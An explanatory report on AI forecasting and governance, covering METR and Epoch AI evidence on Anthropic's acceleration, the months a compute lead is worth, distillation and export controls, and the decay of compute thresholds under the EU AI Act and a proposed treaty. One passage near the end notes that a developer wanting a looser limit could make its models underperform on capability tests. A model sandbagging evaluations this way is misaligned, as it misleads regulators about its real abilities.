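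Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used the same index and got about 40 hours. The estimates differ by a factor of two, and neither was easy to check, because the longest task in METR's suite would take a person about 30 hours. Todd therefore suggested tracking the length of task the model could complete 80% of the time, which he estimated at about six hours. That would have meant six months of progress in two months. METR's chart, reproduced in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, later gave about four hours, so the jump seems to have been real but smaller than either extrapolation.

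Anthropic denied that AI had caused the gains. After interviewing the people involved, the company called the gains it could identify "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details of the advance were sensitive, though outside reviewers received some of them.

Others suspected that more compute was the cause. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic had scaled up pretraining or improved it. Todd warned that Mythos Preview was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not keep repeating. METR later found that training compute did not grow faster overall, which makes this a less likely explanation for the whole year. But one unusually large training run could still explain one jump, and it could easily have coincided with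 the advance by human researchers.

An outsider monitoring the company could in principle see any chips added for a much larger pretraining run, but not a new method. Anthropic has published neither the details of the method nor the model's training compute, so outsiders can't say how much of the year's largest single jump they could have predicted from hardware.

### Was Anthropic only catching up?

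Some sceptics accept that progress has sped up but doubt that AI assistance caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of capability by fitting several curves to past data and comparing how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and the cause was reasoning models, which companies introduced in 2024.

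The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, applies this to METR's result. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the industry's best score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 and kept to the new rate afterwards. OpenAI's models produced this acceleration, while Anthropic's improved at their old rate until late 2025, when that rate also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, and the industry's frontier did not double its speed twice. Nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations may have the same cause, with Anthropic scaling up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to be a plausible cause of OpenAI's acceleration.

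This explanation would fit METR's view that other causes mattered a lot in late 2025, and its concern that Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow. It would also explain why the estimate shrinks when METR includes other developers. It less naturally explains any further rise in 2026. Adopting a method late should change the slope once and then leave it steady, whereas growing help from AI should keep making the line steeper. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, but a year of scores for a handful of models is too little data to tell a straight line from a slowly bending one.

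Naam also thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much AI contributed. His main objection is to the benchmarks. OpenAI and Google have published data on their models' success rates on real work inside the companies. Naam calculates that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, after an adjustment in the models' favour. For Google's models, the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates based on the capabilities index are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

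Part of this gap was expected, because METR measures its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

His data come from Anthropic's competitors and mostly measure how much the models can do, so they don't contradict a doubling in Anthropic's rate of improvement on its own index. But they make METR's caution about easily graded tasks more important. A company can double its speed on such tasks while speeding up much less at the open-ended work that would let AI systems take over research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from 20 November, that public models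 are quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

### Anthropic's own assessment

Anthropic has its own reasons to measure this, because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and its earlier evidence on the subject was weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. It relied on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and did not cover the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating all of it.

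The company's next risk report, in August, also drew partial disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks, including where it stood under the policy. Anthropic gave part of the answer on 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic determined it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold,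 "though this assessment is uncertain". Neither document contains data that would let outsiders check METR's estimate. After METR's report came out, Naam complained that Anthropic still had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's on how its models perform in real research.

### What the data centres would have shown

Suppose an analyst had followed only Anthropic's hardware from October 2025 to October 2026 and assumed that capability would keep growing at the old rate of about 15 points a year. The analyst's forecast for October 2026 would have been some 14 points too low. The earlier calculation of whether the feedback loop sustains itself used 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold rise in effective compute, or about 15 points for a tenfold rise. If Anthropic's index works on a similar scale, the analyst would have underestimated effective compute by a factor of almost nine. Better estimates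 of the company's chips would have done little to correct this, because training compute was growing about as the analyst expected.

Testing Anthropic's public models would have helped, since the company's published estimate had reached 1.7 times the old rate. But the analyst would still have known nothing about Models 2, 3 and 4, which Anthropic could already use in its research.

If Anthropic did use additional research compute, as Tadepalli suspects, that compute would have been the only visible part of the acceleration. But an analyst who found the chips could not have told from outside whether they were running experiments or serving customers. Even METR, after eleven weeks inside the company, had changed its mind several times about what might slow Anthropic down.

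## How many months is a lead in computing power worth?

Counting chips shows how much more computing power one rival has than another. A government preparing for a dangerous capability needs to know how many months the weaker rival will take to match what the stronger one can do now. Working that out requires knowing how fast the weaker rival is improving, and estimates of that speed vary so much that the same tenfold lead in chips could be worth two years or half a year.

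### The conversion

Suppose a leader has R times as much compute as a follower and both use the same methods, so the leader's effective compute is also R times the follower's. If the follower's effective compute grows g-fold each year, it will have grown by a factor of gᵗ after t years. The follower reaches the leader's present level when gᵗ equals R, which gives

t = ln R ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a tenfold lead and threefold yearly growth, t is 2.30 ÷ 1.10, or about 2.1 years.

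The rate g is the follower's yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency multiplied by its yearly growth in compute. If its methods become 6× more efficient each year and its compute grows 5×, g is 30. The table applies the formula to a tenfold lead, using four of the rates from earlier: 3× for pretraining before 2023, 6× for the most capable models in the benchmark study, and 16× and 60×, MIRI's median and rounded average for catch-up.

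| Yearly gain from algorithms | Time gap if the follower adds no chips | Time gap if its compute also grows fivefold a year | Extra time for each doubling of the lead, with no chips added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 10 months | 7.6 months |
| 6× | 15 months | 8 months | 4.6 months |
| 16× | 10 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 5 months | 2 months |

The time a lead lasts grows with the logarithm of its size, so a hundredfold lead in computing power lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one. For the same reason, miscounting chips causes a smaller error than picking the wrong rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve 6× a year, an analyst whose estimate of the rival's compute is off by a factor of 1.4 will misjudge the time gap by about two months. Assuming 3× a year when the true rate is 16× would misjudge the length of a tenfold lead by 15 months.

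The formula assumes that the follower learns every method as soon as the leader does. It also assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, and not on data, skill or access to the leader's own models. R should be the ratio of the compute that the two projects put into their models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, so a ratio between countries is only a rough substitute. Company figures are closer to what the formula needs. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

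### How one improvement helps both sides

Better algorithms and cheaper chips help the leader as well as the follower. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more projects can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time, so the project with the largest budget also improves.

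Suppose that a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training at today's efficiency to be able to break into a corporate network without human help. The leader can afford that now, a follower can afford 10²⁵ and a small company 10²³. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and nobody's budget changes, the follower can train such a model in 15 months and the small company in just under four years. By the time the follower can do so, the leader's 10²⁶ FLOP achieve what 10²⁷ would achieve today, so the leader is still tenfold ahead. The formula therefore gives the time until a rival reaches a fixed level of capability, but the rival may never catch up with the leader.

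The lead can shrink on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further gains there are worth almost nothing and smaller developers catch up. A widening gap in computing power can also lengthen the lead. Pilz and colleagues note that spending on training rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest developers.

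Whether the leader's stronger models protect people from weaker ones depends on the capability. A stronger model may be able to find and fix software flaws before a weaker one exploits them. In biology, Pilz and colleagues think that even a very capable model might not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. In that case the access effect matters most, and the time gap between the leader and others is roughly how long a government has to prepare.

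### What the observed lags imply

Researchers can also measure the time gap directly and run the formula backwards:

g = R^(12 ÷ lag in months)

Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 article in Transformer, puts the lag at about seven months and the US compute advantage at around tenfold. These figures imply that the follower's effective compute grows about 52× a year. If its physical compute grows fivefold a year, algorithmic progress accounts for the remaining 10×, which happens to match Ho's best guess.

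The fivefold figure may be too high for the follower. Epoch AI estimates that total compute quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025 at OpenAI, which is a leader. It estimates that the largest known training run at DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, grew from 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2024 to 9.7 × 10²⁴ in April 2026, or about 2.2× a year. If the follower's compute grew at that rate, algorithms would have to supply about 23×, which is still within the range of the catch-up estimates.

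The lag has also varied widely around its seven-month average, from four months to 14. With a tenfold compute gap, a lag of 14 months implies growth of about 7× a year, and a lag of four months implies 1,000×.

Four months is also the average lag Epoch AI finds between the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and the best closed ones from January to May 2026. Taken literally, growth of 1,000× a year means a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²³ a year from now. A thousand H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed could train it in under five days. Even if compute grew fivefold, algorithms would have to improve 200× a year, far above any of the central estimates for training, so at least one of the inputs or assumptions must be wrong.

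The four-month estimate of the lag is probably too low. For each day, Epoch AI's analysts measured the lag back to the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than the current best open model. They counted the closed model as not significantly better if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of their resampled estimates, which is a lenient test. When they required the open model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months, which lowers the implied growth to 100× a year. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it warns that some companies hosting open models run them badly, which would exaggerate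 the gap on private tests. Doubling the four-month lag gives growth of about 32× a year. Applying both corrections would give a lag of about a year and growth of only 10× a year, but nobody has checked that the two can be combined.

The tenfold compute gap seems roughly right, at least for some pairs of models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as much. Their index scores are 150.0 and 148.2, a difference well within the margin of error. The GPT-5 compute estimate is speculative, however.

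That leaves the assumption that both sides use the same methods.

### What followers take from leaders

Epoch AI points out that if an improvement benefits both sides equally, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. A follower gains on the leader only through something that helps the follower more.

A developer short of chips could invent better methods. It has a strong reason to use fewer chips, and it can take risks on small runs that a leader wouldn't take on a run many times larger. But leaders can run more experiments, and they pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably innovate faster. Leaders may also gain more from the same method. On the curves fitted to the Transformer and the LSTM, if one Transformer run uses ten times as much compute as another,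 an LSTM would need 24 times as much compute to match the larger run as to match the smaller one.

The follower could copy the leader's methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, several developers built their own within months. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. But leaders also copy from followers, especially when followers publish their work. Copying also takes time, since even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its next training run. The formula doesn't include this minimum delay, so the growth rates it gives for lags of three or four months are not very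 meaningful.

A lagging developer's most one-sided advantage is distillation from the leader's models, which takes surprisingly little text. Developers have distilled DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. The gains shrink as the student model gets smaller. On a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it, and describes the evidence as patchy.

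The capability scores give a rough check on this guess. The best open models are 8 points behind. At 15 points for each tenfold rise in effective compute, that is a gap of about 3.4×. If the gap in physical compute is about tenfold, the followers have made up a factor of about three in other ways. Tuning models to public benchmarks could account for part of that factor.

The seven-month Chinese lag therefore fits two explanations equally well. The follower may be closing a tenfold gap at about 52× a year, or distillation and copying may have already reduced the gap to about fourfold while both sides improve about tenfold a year. Under the second explanation, a follower that lost all access to the leader's models and methods would face the full tenfold gap and need about a year to close it, so copying and distillation would shorten the lag by about five months. The second explanation also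 accounts for how followers can match each existing model very quickly without overtaking the leader, since the leader's next model restores the gap and gives them something new to copy.

The boost is unlikely to be steady. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each, a leading laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, and the others then work out what it did and close the gap. An average lag would understate the lead just after such a jump and overstate it just before the next one.

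### Looking back and looking ahead

The formula gives the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Published lags usually measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the forward-looking and backward-looking gaps. They are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed.

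Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, shows how much the two measures of the gap can differ. Scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of about 155.5 for it on Epoch AI's index. That is between the scores of two OpenAI models from earlier in the year, so its backward-looking gap is 4.4 to 5.3 months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, scores about 161. At their present rate of improvement, Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's announcement, with a 90% interval of about 9 to 14 months. Extrapolating only from the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, gives just under nine months.

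Projecting forward gives a longer gap because Anthropic has been improving faster than the rivals behind it. Scaling01 estimates that Anthropic gains 25 index points a year, against 14.3 for OpenAI and 13.8 for Moonshot. If a tenfold compute advantage is worth 11 months instead of seven, the implied growth falls from 52× to about 12× a year. These figures are one commentator's extrapolations from an early score, and the score for Mythos Preview is itself converted from Anthropic's own index.

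The choice of test matters just as much. On the Artificial Analysis index, where agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the score, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this with Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks ten weeks later. But scaling01 points out that none of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published covered cyberattacks, biology or chemistry. The release showed that a Chinese model could match American ones at coding, which may well be relevant to hacking, but it did not test Amodei's claim.

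### Secret methods and export controls

A leader can also keep its methods to itself. If they are S times as efficient as the follower's, the gap in effective compute is R × S and the formula becomes

t = ln(R × S) ÷ ln g

Distillation fits into the same formula as a value of S below 1. Suppose that R is 10 and g is 30 per year, from sixfold growth in algorithmic efficiency and fivefold growth in compute. With equal methods, the time gap is about eight months. If the leader's secret methods are three times as efficient, the gap is 12 months. If the follower gets a threefold boost from distilling the leader's models, the gap is about four months. An outsider counting chips would see the same tenfold gap in all three cases.

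AI developers are becoming more secretive about their methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost no details of GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods spread through leaks, staff who change employers, and independent discovery. If every method reaches the follower a year late and algorithms improve sixfold a year, S is 6. In the example above, the time gap rises from eight months to about 14 months. The delay adds only six months because the follower's progress also comes from its growing stock of chips.

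Governments can't easily stop algorithms from spreading, but they can restrict chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued against American controls on chip exports by saying that the compute needed to train a model like Mythos is "abundantly available in China". Transformer replies that Nvidia's superior chips are the reason for the American lead, and that even a seven-month lead gives the government and American companies time to strengthen their defences before similar models spread. The formula is consistent with parts of both arguments. Controls are unlikely to keep a determined rival below a fixed level of capability permanently, but they can delay it.

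The length of the delay depends on how the controls work. In the same example, a one-time loss of half the rival's chips would add only about two and a half months. If a third of China's compute was smuggled in, as Epoch AI's median estimate suggests, stopping all the smuggling would have made the American advantage 1.5 times as large and added only about a month and a half.

Controls that slow the growth of the rival's compute do more over time, because they widen the gap every year and also reduce g. If the rival's compute only doubled each year while the leader's still grew fivefold, a tenfold advantage would become more than sixtyfold after two years, and the time gap would be about 20 months instead of eight. This assumes the leader's larger runs keep yielding the usual gains. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American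 companies are building very large data centres while China is behind in making its own chips. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening. Leaders can also run more AI systems to speed up their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

The formula depends only on R × S, so secrecy and chip controls are interchangeable in it. Losing a threefold advantage in methods shortens the lead by as many months as letting a rival triple its chips, but outsiders wouldn't see the advantage in methods disappear. Export controls also don't stop a rival from paying to use the leader's model and training on its answers. To prevent that, the leader would have to restrict who can use its best models, a measure Epoch AI lists among the limits on distillation.

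Restricting a model also affects how much of the lead outsiders can use. Pilz and colleagues argue that the months between when a leader discovers a dangerous capability and when that capability spreads are useful only if the leader tests for it and tells the government. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, and the company announced the model on 7 April. Those six weeks are about a fifth of a seven-month lead.

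## How long does a limit on training compute keep its meaning?

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A developer that crosses it may have to notify a regulator, accept inspectors or stop training. The threshold stays fixed while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. A developer that always trains just under the limit can therefore build better models every year, until one can do what lawmakers set the limit to prevent.

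### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The US introduced compute-based reporting rules in October 2023 but revoked them in January 2025. Both systems relied on developers to report their own figures, and neither the EU nor the US set up an independent way to check them.

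In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans, possibly for decades. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could still use existing models.

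The researchers call these numbers their best guesses. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, so they set the limit low. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10²⁴, would both have exceeded it. Countries would also have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored data centre. Even at full speed, 16 H100s would take a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training runs.

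### How quickly a fixed limit decays

The formula for the time gap between two rivals also works here, with the legal limit in place of the weaker rival's compute:

t = ln(compute needed today ÷ limit) ÷ ln(yearly gain from algorithms)

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP today, a thousand times the treaty's limit. The table shows how many years pass before the capability needs less compute than each threshold.

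| Yearly gain from algorithms | 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 10²⁴ FLOP (treaty's ban) | 10²² FLOP (treaty's monitoring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 6× | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 6.4 years |
| 10× | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

Setting the limit ten times lower at the outset would gain about two years at 3×, but only seven months at 60×.

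Which row applies depends partly on whether the 10²⁷ FLOP model already exists when the limit takes effect. The 60× rate applies to followers. If states agreed on the limit before anyone had trained the model, nobody could copy or distil it, and the slower rates for leading projects would be a better guide. If a company had already trained it and offered it to the public, the limit could lose its meaning two to four times as fast. This is a reason to agree on a limit early, even if the number is imperfect.

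### Would algorithms keep improving under a limit?

All these rates come from years in which training runs and research budgets grew quickly. Under the treaty, the largest runs would stop growing, and Forethought's comparison suggested that progress for runs of a fixed size was about half as fast, measured logarithmically. If the same were true under the treaty, a rate of 3× a year would become 1.7×, and the 6.3 years in the table would become 12.6.

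In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. Under the same assumptions as the earlier example of a hardware freeze, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take about 800 years instead of 5.5. The evidence for the model is too weak for any government to plan around that figure, but the difference shows how much the useful life of a compute limit depends on whether research needs a growing supply of chips.

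A limit on the size of training runs also does not limit research. For each of the 36 innovations that Barnett studied, all the published experiments together took at most about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, so the treaty's ban on large runs would not have stopped any of them. Companies that could no longer train giant models might have more chips for experiments. They could also keep using existing models as research assistants, since the treaty would allow those models to keep running. A limit might therefore slow algorithmic progress a lot, or it might barely slow it for some years.

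### Inside the monitored sites and outside them

Barnett's *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, describes two ways in which better algorithms can defeat a treaty of this kind. In the first, training a dangerous model eventually takes less compute than the limit allows, so a developer can do it in a monitored data centre without breaking any rule. States can fix this by lowering the limit, provided they notice in time.

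The second failure happens on clusters too small for the treaty to monitor. Lowering the limit on runs would make this training illegal but would not help anyone detect it. Sixteen H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed perform about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, an eighth of the treaty's limit. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a model that needs the full limit would come within reach of such a cluster just under two years later. At 6× a year it would take about 14 months, and at 60×, six months. States that did nothing after the first failure would have only that long before the second.

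Barnett adds that distributed training, in which many separate clusters work on one model, would make small clusters more useful, so the second failure would come sooner. He mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and lowering the limit on their size as possible responses.

Both failures are hard to reverse. Barnett puts algorithmic progress among developments that are almost impossible to undo. Training a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but anyone who has a copy can run it on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and no known method lets one state prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Once someone had trained a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor inference as well as training, and inference is much harder to monitor.

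### A first filter

In a 2024 essay on the limitations of compute thresholds, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 illustrate her point, since a threshold set between the compute used to train each would probably have caught GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the stronger model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also notes a dispute over whether thresholds should cover only pretraining or also post-training and inference.

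Defenders of thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, answer that training compute is only an initial filter, which identifies models that may pose a high risk so that regulators can examine them more closely. A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it, when there is no model to test yet. This argument works well for a law like the EU's, where crossing the threshold leads to more scrutiny. It is weaker for a ban, which allows everything below the threshold, because nobody examines most of those models more closely.

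Even as a filter, a fixed compute threshold comes to cover too many models while missing some that are as capable as those it once caught. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP would grow from 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. Regulators who want to look closely at only a few leading models would have to keep raising the threshold, and one group of experts has advised the EU to move it to 10²⁶. But with a threshold ten times higher, developers could reach the capability in the table without crossing it two years sooner if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, and more than a year sooner at 6×. A single threshold can't both rise with the leading models and fall with the compute needed for a given capability, so lawmakers have to decide which to track.

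### Lowering the number

Legal procedures for changing a threshold already exist. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note that the European Commission can update the EU's threshold without full approval from the parliament. They recommend that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise any such limit. Miotti and Wasil, who drafted a treaty, want states to review the limit in Geneva at least once a year. Ansari notes that the EU law has no formula for adjusting the threshold.

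To keep the same capability out of reach, states have to divide the limit each year by that year's gain from algorithms. But published estimates of the annual gain run from 3× to 60×. If a panel assumed 3× when the true gain was 10×, its limit would be more than ten times too high after two years. Each limit also has to last until the next meeting, so the panel must allow for progress that hasn't happened yet. Scher and colleagues worry most about sudden jumps, since another method as important as the Transformer could appear between meetings. With steady progress, states would at least see that the agreement was becoming unstable.

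Frequent cuts would also change whom the rule affects. If a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP has to fall 6× a year, it will be about 4.6 × 10²¹ after three years. One server with eight H100s, running at a quarter of peak speed, could reach that in under four weeks. A rule that first applied to companies with a thousand chips or more would then apply to anyone with a single server. The lower limit would ban models no more capable than those banned at the start, but the regulator would have far more people to watch and would probably meet far more opposition.

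Lowering the limit also does nothing about models that developers have already trained legally. If a panel finds this year that last year's limit was too high, it can only prevent future models.

### Letting tests set the number

A panel needs evidence to choose the new threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving AI models a broad set of capability tests and adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous record. They would still use the threshold, not test results, to decide which training runs may start, because tests cover only dangers that researchers have already thought of. They also call for a wide safety margin until the science of testing improves.

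This would replace a guess about the average rate of progress with an observation. If a new model matched the old record with a quarter of the compute, the panel would divide the limit by four. Some of the earlier disputes about measurement would also matter less. The speed with which Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 was a poor guide to the yearly rate of progress, but a panel would still have been right to lower the limit afterward, because it needs to track the least compute that reaches a capability, whatever the reason for the reduction.

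However, the panel would learn about each saving only after a developer had used it. If the model that set the new record was itself dangerous, the panel would adjust the limit too late to prevent its training. The method also requires developers to disclose their training compute truthfully, which the leading companies mostly don't do. Under a strict ban, fewer models would be available to test, because nobody could train new ones near the limit. Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. A developer that wanted a higher limit would also have a reason to make its models do badly on the tests.

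### Watching smaller clusters

Lower thresholds are useful only if someone can detect the runs they prohibit, so states would also have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters. Scher and colleagues expect that, if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, this limit would have to fall threefold each year to keep the same level of assurance. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. With a sixfold yearly gain, it would fall below one in under two years.

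The unused margin in the draft treaty would delay this for a while, since 16 H100s initially couldn't reach the limit within a year. But monitoring would eventually have to extend to ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

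Chips that count their own operations might reduce the need for inspectors at every small site. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy them widely enough, a total of five and a half to eight years. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train would fall below the treaty's limit in about the same time. At 6× a year, it would fall below the limit sooner. Older chips without the counters would also remain in use.

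### Restricting the research

The remedies discussed so far try to keep up with algorithmic progress, but Scher and colleagues would also try to stop it. They acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but a treaty that limited only compute would still let AI capabilities grow through better algorithms. They also worry about entirely new approaches to AI that might need far less compute than current ones. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

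The draft treaty would ban research that advances general AI capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify, but would allow specialised systems, such as software for self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden work. Governments could interview them regularly, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP used only methods from an approved list, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. States have restricted research on nuclear and chemical weapons before, but this shows only that such rules are possible, as Scher and colleagues say of all their precedents.

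Even if the restrictions worked only partly, they would do more than a lower compute limit. Cutting the yearly gain from 6× to 2× would extend the time before the 10²⁷ FLOP capability can be reached within the treaty's limit from 3.9 years to ten. To get the same delay from the limit alone, states would have to set it more than 50,000 times lower, at about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is less than the original Transformer experiments used in 2017.

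Enforcing the restrictions would be difficult, though. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably also keep them out of classified research programmes, and its rivals would then suspect it of cheating even if it wasn't. Barnett thinks the small number of leading researchers offers some protection, because a government could hardly recruit many of them in secret. That protection would disappear once AI systems could do the research themselves.

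It is also hard to say where AI research begins. In small-scale tests by Patel and Han, better training data saved more compute than better recipes did. A ban on new network designs would not cover progress from better data, while a ban on improving data would affect many people who don't consider themselves AI researchers. A list of approved methods could in principle include approved data, but inspectors could enforce it only on the runs they can see.

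### Advancing through chips instead of algorithms

The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two countries hold back new algorithms but let monitored projects use more and more chips, rather than freezing training compute.

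A covert project can copy an algorithm that someone else has discovered, but it can't copy a data centre. Plan A would make nearly all AI research public so that outsiders could judge whether it was safe. It very roughly estimates that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would then reach covert projects, compared with about 14% if researchers had to live and work inside sealed data centres. Plan A accepts this leakage because it treats bad regulation as a greater danger than covert projects, and it tries to limit the damage by reducing the number of new algorithms that could leak.

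Suppose the monitored projects increase their effective compute a hundredfold. If the whole increase comes from new algorithms, and two-thirds of it (on a logarithmic scale) leaks to a covert project, that project's effective compute grows about 22-fold and the gap widens by a factor of less than five. If the whole increase comes from chips, the covert project gains nothing and the gap widens a hundredfold.

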